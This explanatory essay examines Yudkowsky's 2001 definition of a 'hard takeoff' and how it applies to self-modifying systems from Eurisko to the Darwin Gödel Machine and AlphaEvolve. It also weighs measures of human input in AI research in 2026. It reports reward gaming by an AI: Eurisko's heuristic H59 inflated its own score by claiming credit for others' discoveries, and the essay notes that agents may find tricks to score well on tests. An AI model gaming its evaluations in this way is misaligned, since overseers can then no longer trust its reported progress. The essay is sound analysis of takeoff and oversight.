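# What "hard takeoff" means: self-improvement that sustains itself past human intelligence

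## The 2001 definition and its setting

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a "takeoff" is the transition from machines at or below human intelligence to machines far above it. Most writers today call a takeoff "hard" if it is quick and "soft" if it takes years or decades. An older definition leaves out speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, a mailing-list message of 5 August, used "hard takeoff" for a process in which an AI keeps improving itself, with no significant further help from people, until it is well past human intelligence. He added that the term does not mean the moment when an AI starts to modify its own code. The message is short and informal, and most of it is about the order in which one might build the parts of a thinking machine.

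Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which began in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its mission shifted over the years from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. In 2001 it still planned to build friendly AI itself, though it had only one full-time person, as Yudkowsky told impatient volunteers that April in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal* (2001). He used "Singularity" to mean the arrival of intelligence greater than human. Six days before the takeoff message, in *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), he reposted an old letter to a programmers' magazine objecting that the term had not historically meant the rapid pace of technical change.

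The Institute planned to get there with a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and improve its own design. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* later described the attraction of such a system as its ability to learn to be intelligent on its own. Its programmers only have to write a system below human level that can improve itself the rest of the way.

"Friendly AI" was the other half of the programme. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly", with a capital, to mean benevolent, and set out the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought would produce a benevolent AI. The word concerns whether the AI's actions help or harm people and has little to do with a pleasant manner.

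Much of this discussion took place on SL4, the mailing list that received the August message. In *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, a subscriber writing as Arctic Fox (2001) listed its recent topics: an open-source seed AI, the public's reaction to the Singularity, and how the Institute should handle the media.

### The quarrel over fast and slow

People on SL4 and the older Extropians list mostly took it for granted that machines would one day think as well as humans, but they had disagreed for some years about what would happen next. *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998) quotes the philosopher Max More, who had no doubt that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead "immediately to drastically superintelligent thinkers". A reply in the same thread, *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, contains an early form of the argument against him. Each gain in intelligence either makes the AI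 efficient enough to produce the next gain or does not, so a seed AI should advance in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow progress only where people step in or add computing power. According to this argument, an AI that improves itself without human help will also improve quickly. The 2001 definition keeps the condition that the AI needs no human help but does not include a requirement about speed.

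Ben Goertzel was the best-known figure on the slow side. From 1997 to 2000, his company, Webmind, had worked on what Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, called "real AI", meaning programs with general intelligence, self-awareness and autonomy. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, described him as thinking of a Friendly AI that grows in intelligence slowly and still works within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

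This is one side's account of the other, but Goertzel's own letters fit it fairly well. In January 2001 Goertzel (2001), in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, his online journal, imagined a population of AIs, some serving rival commercial interests, all wanting more computing resources. An AI that was unsure whether a change to itself would help might test the change on a copy. He expected the first AIs able to reproduce without human assistance to be Friendly enough to want Friendly offspring, but he doubted that this would still hold ninety-nine generations later. He thought AIs would find other AIs more interesting and gradually give humans a lower priority, not that they would come to hate people. Goertzel gave no dates, and generations of software could be short, so the letters do not commit him to a slow rise. But they describe a long succession of competing systems, not one machine running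 far ahead of everybody.

Yudkowsky stated the two positions most bluntly in May 2001. Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, had complained that the fast path assumed a lot of magic, since somebody would have to build a superintelligence and also make it wise. In *Re: making microsingularities*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that it did not. On the fast path, an AI that reaches a certain threshold "flashes off to superintelligence in relatively short order". On the slow path, people build a human-equivalent AI that stays at that level for fifty years, an idea he called "silly" and "screamingly anthropomorphic". This was hardly fair to Goertzel, whose AI does keep getting smarter. Yudkowsky's two paths leave out a steady rise over decades. The August definition keeps the idea of a threshold past which the AI no longer stays at the same level.

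Even so, the two men were on good terms. When Goertzel asked for a paper on how to make Webmind's existing design Friendly, Yudkowsky set aside his other work and wrote one in about a week. Webmind collapsed right afterwards, and the Institute lost the test case it had been hoping for.

### Three stages on the way up

GISAI, in the title of the August message, stands for "General Intelligence and Seed AI", the Institute's design for such a system. Yudkowsky began by separating it from Flare, a programming language that the Institute had asked for. Flare was supposed to make programs easy for other programs to examine and alter. The Flare project's *proj overview* explains that this would let the AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code". When Dmitriy Myshkin took charge of the language, he wrote in *Fwd: flare announcement* that he hoped it would speed GISAI along. Yudkowsky replied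 to expectations of that kind that Flare was a useful tool but would not shape the AI. He then set out what would have to work, and in what order, and grouped these steps into three stages.

Stage I is the reach for general intelligence. The parts of the AI first work separately and then together, to produce a single "choreographed" thought. Here the programmers choose the thought in advance and debug the machinery until it comes out, without writing any special code to fake the result. After that, work proceeds on three tracks:

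- On the symbol track, the programmers code a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand. Later they delete it and place the AI in a simple model world where the concept is obvious and useful, to see whether it forms the concept itself. Forming the concept "number" unaided lies at the far, very difficult end.
- On the thought track, the AI goes from fixed patterns with a few blanks to thoughts as free as grammatical sentences.
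- On the deliberation track, it goes from one thought set off by arrangement to real sequences of thoughts.

Yudkowsky guessed that one could teach the AI tic-tac-toe once it had reached the end of the deliberation track but was only partway along the other two. He assumed that the AI would already be altering itself in the background by then, with rules of thumb altering other rules of thumb, as in Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. Yudkowsky called this "unintelligent self-modification" because no understanding of the design guides it.

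In April a contributor who signed himself "Ben", almost certainly Goertzel, compared his plans with Yudkowsky's. McCuller (2001) quotes the message in *RE: A fairly concrete path to the Singularity*. Ben thought Yudkowsky wanted self-modification early, perhaps from the first stage, as the best way to reach a fairly intelligent AI at all. He was not sure this was wrong, but after a lot of thought he had found no good way to do it.

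In stage II the AI applies its general intelligence to its own design and comes to understand how it works. The stage ends with what Yudkowsky called the "drop into machine code", when the AI leaves Flare, the language its programmers gave it, and runs on low-level code it has written for itself. The two stages overlap a good deal, since the builders start working toward deliberate self-modification before the machinery for deliberation is complete.

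Stage III raises the AI's skills, above all in design, to the human level. More hardware can contribute to this or accompany it. The stage lasts until the Singularity. Yudkowsky wrote that the work would now look "more like teaching and less like programming". He expected it to go faster than the earlier stages but allowed that it might take more human input in total, because a teacher can work at a much higher level than a programmer. On this plan, an AI that has completely rewritten itself may still depend heavily on people.

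### The wording

Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff in one sentence, directly after the stages. In a hard takeoff, the AI "has begun climbing a self-improvement curve" that "does not require significant additional human input" and "does not halt until human intelligence has been transcended by a significant margin".

The AI therefore has to drive its own improvement. "Additional" means that work people did before the takeoff began doesn't count, even if it included decades of programming. "Significant" allows some help afterwards, though Yudkowsky didn't specify how much. A stage III AI that cannot improve without human help falls outside the definition, even if it has rewritten all its own code.

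The self-improvement must also continue past human intelligence. If an AI improves itself for a year without help and then stalls below the human level, that year was not a hard takeoff, although it would have looked like one at the time. The words "has begun" refer to the start of the process, but whether a period of self-improvement is the start of a hard takeoff depends on what happens later, so an observer at the time could only forecast it.

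Finally, the AI must end up well above human intelligence. One that matched a good human engineer and then stopped improving would not qualify. Yudkowsky again wrote "significant" without specifying an amount.

Yudkowsky's August definition required no particular starting level and set no time limit. The missing time limit is surprising, because he expected rapid progress and *Creating Friendly AI* defines the same term by days or hours. Eleven days after the August message, he corrected Charles Hixson, who had taken one of his old essays literally. Hixson assumed that computer speed doubles in eighteen months and that each further doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings then add up to 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months, and the curve goes vertical in March 2004. In *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that this had been a metaphor, which would apply only once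 human-equivalent AI researchers were running on the hardware. Given such an AI, he thought the curve would probably go vertical after a couple of weeks, because better software and extra hardware would be enough to carry the AI to superintelligence. This was a prediction about how long the climb would take, and a thirty-year climb could still meet every condition in the August definition.

### What he denied, and when he thought it could start

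Yudkowsky added, partly in capitals, that neither an AI's first changes to its own code nor the end of stage II is by definition a hard takeoff. He granted that a takeoff might begin with the first self-modification, if that change set off a climb that never needed help again. But this would be a discovery about that particular AI and would not follow from the meaning of the term. The distinction mattered for his own plan, in which the AI already modifies itself in stage I, while its builders are still trying to teach it tic-tac-toe. If self-modification alone made a hard takeoff, one would be under way at that stage.

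He did not say whose usage he was correcting, but the term was certainly in loose use. *Re: singularity logic loop* (Yudkowsky, 2002) quotes a subscriber called spike66, who remembered people discussing soft and hard takeoffs at Extro 5, a transhumanist conference. Spike66 understood a hard takeoff to mean that the AI writes all the necessary software without human guidance in the last few minutes before the Singularity, then moves every thinking creature into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. He asked whether this was about right. Yudkowsky objected to the simulation but did not comment on the claim that the software would be written in a few minutes.

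In the August message, Yudkowsky gave three answers to the question of when a hard takeoff could start, each for a different purpose. A conservative planner should assume that "humanstyle" intelligence arrives only in stage III, after a great deal of work. Anyone responsible for Friendliness should assume that a takeoff could conceivably begin in stage II or even stage I. This was the overdesign he had urged on Goertzel the year before, and it led him to want the work on Friendliness finished, or at least certain safeguards in place, before any takeoff began. Speaking freely, he thought a takeoff was likely after the AI had humanstyle intelligence but significantly before it had human-equivalent intelligence. He did not define these two terms. The natural reading is that a humanstyle AI thinks the way people do, forming concepts and deliberating with them, but less well than a person. If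 that is right, he expected the AI to pass the human level partway through the takeoff, when it was already driving its own improvement.

Yudkowsky took the possibility of an early start seriously because he did not know which parts of an AI were necessary for a hard takeoff. He believed he knew how to build many parts that would together be sufficient. But AIs have many advantages that humans lack, and these might make up for a missing part, so a takeoff might begin before his AI had every ability that people rely on.

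## Why modifying its own code is not yet a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky's denial separates three things that people often confuse. Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own code, parameters or methods, helpful or not. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or a successor in a way that makes the improved system better at producing the next improvement. A hard takeoff in the 2001 sense requires recursive self-improvement that sustains itself past human intelligence. So a program can rewrite itself and get worse, or get better at improving itself for a while and then stop improving. Both happened with Eurisko, Yudkowsky's model for unintelligent self-modification.

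### Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to explore elementary mathematics. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in the programming language LISP, made small changes to the code, and checked whether the result defined anything interesting, which it often did. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided the search, and Lenat attributed AM's eventual failure to its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. He thought he could fix this simply by having the program explore heuristics as well, but he admitted in *EURISKO* (1983) that the first successes took about six years.

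Eurisko stores a heuristic in the same form as any other concept, as a record with labelled slots for details such as its conditions, its actions and an estimate of its worth from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics act on concepts, so one heuristic can rewrite another.

Lenat traced one case in which Eurisko modified H12, a heuristic that had worked many times. Another heuristic was to generalise any operator with a good record, so Eurisko added generalising H12 to its task list. To carry out the task, it used a third heuristic to replace the AND that joined H12's conditions with OR. The new version signalled much more often that it might be relevant, but it was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote a few new heuristics, each of which would have blocked the change. One of them forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these rules were probably too broad,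 so Eurisko followed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results. It kept the rule about AND and OR permanently.

The edit to H12 was self-modification, but it improved nothing. It did lead to a rule that made later edits slightly better, which is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale.

Other edits did harm. Lenat had stored the program's control code, which determines what it works on next, in the same editable form because he wanted Eurisko to rewrite it. Its rewrites always caused bugs. Another heuristic, H59, rose almost to the top of the scale of worth soon after the program created it, because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture earned a high rating. The heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he eventually set aside a small part that the program could not change.

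Eurisko's best-known success came in a wargame, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat and his colleagues entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, and gave the program a conventional fleet of twenty large ships to start from. Eurisko generated altered fleets, ran simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules, which narrowed the next round of alterations. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules to close the loopholes it had used, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour.

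The second win is better evidence of recursion, because what the program learned in 1981 helped it in 1982. It had formed a rule that good designs in this game are nearly, but not quite, extreme, which it used to quickly design a ship that filled a key role in the new fleet. Lenat saw something similar when he used Eurisko to simulate biological evolution. The simulated animals hardly progressed when mutations were random, but progressed quickly once heuristics guided them.

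Lenat did a good deal of this work himself. After every twelve hours or so of machine time, he reviewed the output, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program about 40%, adding that neither could have won alone.

The gains also did not carry over from one subject to the next without help. In about 500 hours on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics, but none of these was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already found what there was to find in those fields, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

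Eurisko's success in finding new heuristics depended heavily on how Lenat wrote the existing ones. At first each had one block of code for its conditions and another for its actions. Many blocks were over a page long, and changing them almost always produced rubbish. Changes began to yield a good share of useful heuristics only after Lenat split the blocks into specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. But the program would start to flounder again unless it gained about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics. Eurisko could define some of these slots itself. Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that learning new heuristics was much more difficult than anyone had realised, and that representation plays a crucial part in it.

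According to the encyclopedia on LessWrong, an online forum, Eurisko's main limit was that somebody had to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics for every subject. This led Lenat to begin Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts. He stopped entering the wargame competition after the organisers said they would cancel it if he entered again.

No generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared, and other researchers disagreed about how much anyone had learned from this work. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would explain its successes and failures. Haase (1987) gave Lenat more credit in *Discovery Systems*, writing that researchers usually dropped an AI project after a handful of examples, whereas Lenat had gone on to explain AM's problems and try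 to fix them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more rigorous self-modifying program, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. In practice, such proofs are infeasible for almost any interesting change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced proof with testing.

The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a large language model and a Python program that tells the model how to work and gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads the log of its own test results, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code, which creates a new agent. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins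 the archive; otherwise the system discards it. The discarded agents are clear examples of self-modification without self-improvement, since they rewrote themselves and lost the ability to do it again.

The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks selected from SWE-bench, a test based on open-source software projects, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes behind these gains were practical. For example, the agents became able to view part of a file by line number, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best.

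To test whether better agents were also better at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original agent making all the changes. Progress came early but tapered off quickly, and the final score was lower than the full system's. This is fairly good evidence of recursive self-improvement in a narrow field. Such improvement is easier to achieve in coding than elsewhere, because rewriting a coding agent is itself a coding task. The researchers also assumed that a higher score on coding tests meant a greater ability to self-improve.

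In another test without the archive, each new agent had to build on the latest one, and one bad edit made every later edit harder. With the archive, the system could recover from setbacks. On SWE-bench, new agents scored below their parents at rounds 4 and 56, but their descendants went on to beat all earlier agents.

People set the tests, the language model, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and these stayed fixed throughout the experiment. The researchers expected that such agents could one day rewrite the scripts that train the model, but left this out because training is expensive. How much the rewritten code helped depended heavily on the model, which no agent in the experiment could improve. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent scored 19.0% and the best agent 59.5%, while with o3-mini the same two agents scored 23.0% and 33.0%.

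A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The experiment stopped at 80 rounds, so it is unclear where the gains would have levelled off. The best agent was still behind the leading closed-source ones, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would have closed the gap. They thought further progress would probably require better reasoning and more efficient use of computing power.

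### AlphaEvolve and the systems of 2026

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also keeps a population of programs and tests altered versions, but those programs are candidate solutions to a user's problem. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model changes some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results. The best then go into the next round.

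People set up each search. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which is about computing on encrypted data with Google's AI chips, a programmer begins by supplying expert instructions, a first example of code and the evaluator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts needed many months to find the constraints and rewards that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

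AlphaEvolve improves solutions to problems that each have their own scale, so unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it has no starting and final score of its own. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. This comparison measures how well the two systems solve problems, and does not show that either gets better at improving itself.

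In this ordinary use, AlphaEvolve does not modify itself, but it could still contribute to recursive self-improvement. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists among AlphaEvolve's applications scheduling work in data centres and finding faster code for matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing in a language model. Suppose engineers use the faster code to train a better model and then run AlphaEvolve on that model. The next search may well find even better code. Each turn of this loop would make the next more productive, even though no program edits its own code and people carry the results from one step to the next.

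Most later systems instead let agents alter more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, describes several. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own code while it is running. Live-SWE-Agent also changes as it runs, mainly by making itself new tools during a software task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of an entire "clade", the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. This comes closer to measuring recursive self-improvement than one agent's test score does, since an agent may do well on a test and still have poor descendants.

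According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and the newer Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This removes one of the restrictions on the Darwin Gödel Machine. The paper calls both systems "fully open-ended" and credits them with gains in more than one domain. But being able to change the procedure does not guarantee that the changes will be good or that the gains will continue. Eurisko, for example, could edit its control code, but its edits only ever broke it.

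### Should a takeoff date from the first self-modification?

One reasonable argument for the usage that Yudkowsky rejected is that people can observe an AI's first change to its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive shows which agent made which change. Eurisko's records had slots for each concept's creator and creation time, so Lenat could in principle have looked up the minute when the program wrote its first heuristic.

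People can also date such an event without knowing what happens next. Under the 2001 definition, people at the time can only forecast whether a hard takeoff has begun, so the definition is of little use to an engineer who has to decide today whether to stop a run.

One can also argue that it is safest to treat an AI's first edit to its own code as the start of a hard takeoff, since any edit might turn out to be the start. Yudkowsky himself, in his advice on Friendliness, allowed for a takeoff as early as stage I.

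If modifying its own code were enough for a hard takeoff, Eurisko would have begun one on a Xerox workstation around 1980. Its results included a heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' work and a winning entry in a wargame. Anyone could now begin another, because the lost code has been found. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, recounts how a discussion in November 2023 led people to find it among Lenat's old Stanford files. A version that seveno4 posted on GitHub runs on present-day computers using Medley Interlisp, a revival of the old programming environment. Each run of the Darwin Gödel Machine would also be a hard takeoff, even if every new agent were unable to edit code. People would soon ignore warnings of a hard takeoff if they were issued in all these cases.

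This reading is also not always the cautious one. An AI could design a more capable successor from scratch without changing its own code, and AlphaEvolve doesn't change its own code when its results help engineers train a better model. By this test, a hard takeoff would not have begun in either case, however fast the successors improved. The 2001 wording is not perfectly clear here either, because "self-improvement" has to include making successors. But it at least focuses on whether ability is growing and whether that growth still requires people.

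The advice to be cautious does not depend on how "hard takeoff" is defined. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and monitored the changes the agents made. They took these precautions because self-modifying systems pose special risks, and did not need to claim that a takeoff was under way. It can make sense to start being careful at the first self-modification even if little comes of it, as with Eurisko.

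### Claims that recursive self-improvement has begun

The term "recursive self-improvement" is ambiguous in the same way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, cites Yudkowsky's 2001 work for the term and then uses it "very inclusively". Its definition covers every division of labour, from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and applies whether an AI improves its own files or builds an entirely new system. Under this definition, the gains may lead to an intelligence explosion, speed up progress by a fixed multiple, or soon stop.

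This is a sensible choice for a paper about the mathematics of feedback, which should not assume in its definition that the feedback will be strong. However, it sets a low bar for saying that recursive self-improvement has begun. The paper's early examples of AI contributing to AI research include a system from 2016 that found better methods for training neural networks and one from 2022 that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices. Eurisko would easily meet the definition, even though Lenat did 60% of the work.

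Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". For this to be true, AI systems must be helping to build better AI systems, which in turn help more with the next ones, but people may still be doing much of the work. Amodei presumably meant more than Forethought's minimum, since by that standard the process had started years earlier.

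Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called recursive self-improvement not far off. This implies that it has not begun, so his remark makes sense only under a stricter definition, perhaps one that requires AI to do most of the research itself. He and Amodei could therefore agree about everything happening in their laboratories and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

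Neither remark by itself is a claim that a hard takeoff in the 2001 sense has begun. A company whose models write most of the code for their successors might be close to meeting the condition about human help or far from it, depending on what its researchers contribute and whether the work would stall without them.

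## What counts as significant human input

Yudkowsky's definition allows some human help during a hard takeoff, as long as it is not "significant". Significance would be hard to measure in his own third stage, which might take more human input in total but far less programming. He expected people to teach the AI whatever they knew or whatever it asked about, and to try to bring its understanding of design, cognition and "philosophy" up to the human level. Whether this help seemed significant could depend on whether one counted hours of human work or human programmers.

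Teaching can also be a tiny part of the work of creating an AI. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, recalls Alan Turing's estimate that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an adult mind. Turing proposed writing a child's mind instead and educating it. Hall estimates that this education would take some fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, less than 1% of the effort of programming the adult mind. But the child machine would presumably not get far without its teacher, so a contribution's size is a poor guide to whether the AI needs it.

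### What people put in

People can write code for an AI, teach it, choose its goals, approve its changes, or supply it with chips, power, data and money. Code and teaching clearly count as additional input if people provide them after self-improvement has begun. Choosing goals should count too, even though a person may need only a minute to write a goal that keeps thousands of machines running for a month.

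Approval is harder to classify because it can delay the work without contributing to it. Suppose a company requires a person to sign off on every change, and that person has never rejected one. The AI's improvement doesn't depend on these approvals and would be faster without them, so they shouldn't stop the process from counting as a hard takeoff. If the person regularly catches mistakes that would have ruined the next version, the improvement does depend on the approvals.

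It seems reasonable to ignore supplies, such as electricity, that continue at their present level, just as we don't credit a physicist's discoveries to the farmer who grows her food. If they counted as human input, no AI could begin a hard takeoff until it ran its own power stations. Yudkowsky probably didn't mean this, since he listed extra computing power among the things that might carry the AI through stage III. But if each generation of the AI needs ten times as many chips as the last, the people who build the chip factories are contributing to every improvement.

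In October 2026, Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, denied that models were close to repeatedly building better successors. He cited heavier training demands and limited supplies of chips and electricity, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

Data can be treated similarly. A steady stream of new corrections from human experts counts as "additional" input, while text that people wrote before the self-improvement began does not. Whether money counts depends on what it buys.

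### Three tests

The simplest test is the share of the work that people do, measured in hours, tasks or lines of code. Lenat applied a version of this test when he gave himself 60% of the credit for Eurisko's win. The result depends heavily on the unit. For example, people might write only 10% of the code but account for half of the hours because they choose all the experiments.

A second test is whether people or the system drive most of the improvement. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the "crossover" as the point beyond which the system's own actions contribute more to its further improvement than people's work on it does. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, quotes this definition. In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it, divided by the difficulty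 of improving it. After the crossover, most of that effort comes from the system, so each gain in intelligence adds noticeably to the effort behind the next.

The guide restates the crossover as the point where most of a project's inputs are its own outputs. Its example is Google. Suppose Google makes searching the internet 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast, which is far too small a gain to notice. But suppose Google also fed its staff, drove them around and organised their thoughts. A 10% gain in all these services at once might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and Google would have reached the crossover.

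The third test is how much progress would slow if people stopped helping. To set aside the question of supplies, we can assume people keep running the existing power stations and data centres but do nothing else for the AI.

These tests can give conflicting results. Suppose AI agents do 95% of a laboratory's work, measured in hours. Researchers spend the other 5% proposing ideas, which produce 70% of the gains. If the researchers left, progress would slow by only a tenth, because the agents could propose ideas almost as good. People do little of the work and the laboratory could nearly do without them, but it has not reached the crossover because they still produce most of the improvement.

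Suppose the agents in this laboratory propose all the ideas, and the researchers spend their 5% checking whether each apparent gain is real. Only the researchers can tell a better model from one that has found a trick for scoring well. Eurisko's H59, for example, scored well by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries. If the researchers left, the agents would soon be building on false results and progress would stop, even though the human share is still 5% and the agents seem to drive the improvement.

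The third test best fits the 2001 wording, because Yudkowsky wrote of a climb that "does not require" significant human input. It also avoids the second test's problem of dividing credit, which nobody can do when both sides are indispensable. Lenat said that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone, so his 60% was at best a judgement about effort.

The third test also has problems. The agents might keep making progress for months using ideas that people had left behind, so the test would have to run for a long time. It is unclear how much progress would have to slow for human input to count as significant. If progress fell to a tenth of its former rate but still carried the AI well past human intelligence, one could argue that the climb never required people, since the definition has no time limit. Slowing is therefore weaker evidence of dependence than stopping. Laboratories do not withdraw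 their researchers to run such a test, although one could leave a single line of research to its agents for a few months and compare it with the rest.

### Why a small human share can matter

Suppose a process takes ten days, and each step has to wait for the one before. People do one day of the work, and AI does the other nine. If AI's part becomes instantaneous, the process still takes one day. That is ten times as fast as before, and no further improvement in AI's part can speed it up.

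More generally, if people do a fraction *h* of the original work and AI becomes *s* times as fast at the rest, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). When *h* is a tenth, this gives the following results.

| Speed-up of the AI's part | Speed-up of the whole | People's share of the time taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 92% |
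| Instantaneous | 10 times | 100% |

People do the same work in every row. As the AI gets faster, their part takes up more of the total time, until the process is only as fast as they are. If nobody else can do their part, the process stops when they leave, so a share of 10%, or even 1%, can be significant.

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic ran into it when its model, Claude, began producing so much code that human review became the constraint. Claude now does some of the reviewing too. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic estimates that if an automated Claude reviewer had checked every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai and missed the rest.

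The maximum speed-up rises as people's share of the work shrinks. Cutting that share from a tenth to a twentieth raises the maximum from ten times to twenty. Anthropic suggests that setting the direction of research is only a single-digit percentage of the work and argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to do it well. If direction-setting stayed at a fixed share of a strictly sequential process, compounding would end at a speed-up of 100 times for a 1% share, or about 11 times for a 9% share. For progress to keep compounding beyond that, each human decision would have to steer more and more work.

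This is possible because real research is not strictly sequential. People can choose the next experiment while the last one is still running, and agents can try many approaches at once. Even with a tenfold limit on the speedup, a year of research would take about five weeks, so people can remain necessary to a process that has become much faster.

### Is one AI the right unit?

All three tests depend on separating the system that improves itself from everything outside it. J. Storrs Hall and K. Eric Drexler give reasons to doubt that this system should be defined as a single AI.

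Hall discussed the "bootstrap fallacy", AI researchers' name for the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit. They called it a fallacy because every learning program so far, including Eurisko, had eventually stopped improving. Hall thought this was true of existing programs but not of all possible ones, mainly because of the history of science. A single scientist has limited memory, grows old and dies, but the scientific community keeps learning, apparently without any upper bound. He concluded that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the scientific community. But he also noted that an AI able to build its equal might still be unable to improve itself without limit. On this view, a single human-level AI might stop improving even though a large society of them would continue.

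Hall has also argued that a young AI would do better to specialise and buy everything else it needs on the market, because the rest of the world is also improving chips, software and power supplies, and one new machine could hardly keep up with all of it. The AI might become very capable, but much of its improvement would come from other people's work. *Superintelligence 6* gives this some support. It accepts that effort on AI would increase as people became interested, but argues that this is far from showing that one project could rival the whole world in producing useful inputs for itself.

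One reply is that an AI could specialise in AI research, where it can use what it produces to do further research. A reader who commented on the guide observed that a program good at optimising algorithms could work on its own source code without knowing anything about the outside world. Such an AI would need little from the market until it had used up the gains available on its existing hardware, and nobody knows how large those gains are.

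Another reply accepts Hall's picture. If people make the goods that the AI buys, and the AI cannot keep improving without better goods, then it needs significant human input and is not in a hard takeoff. This gives a reason to think hard takeoffs are unlikely, but leaves the definition intact.

Drexler's objection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) concerns how AI development is organised. He describes AI taking over the tasks of AI research as a collection of separate services, including one that develops new services. The technology improves recursively across the whole system without any agent having to rewrite itself. He expects self-modifying agents to become less useful as they become easier to build, because the world would already have very capable services by then.

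Yudkowsky wrote his conditions for one AI, but they make just as much sense for many AI services counted together as the "self". The question is then whether the services could keep improving one another without people. Drexler distinguishes human participation in research from guidance and monitoring, which he thinks can take place outside the central research loop without slowing it down. His system could meet the condition about human input if people only watch the loop and decide what to use its results for, but not if the research would stop making useful progress without their guidance.

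The "self" in self-improvement can also be defined too broadly. The world economy has improved itself for centuries without outside help, but only because it includes everyone who does the work. For the definition to mean anything, the "self" must exclude people, though it can include any number of AI systems. An AI that buys chips from a factory run entirely by other AIs would then use no human input.

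### The evidence from 2026

Most available figures concern the human share of the work. The broadest is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI (described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*). At AL0, the lowest level, AI plays no part. At AL3, it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

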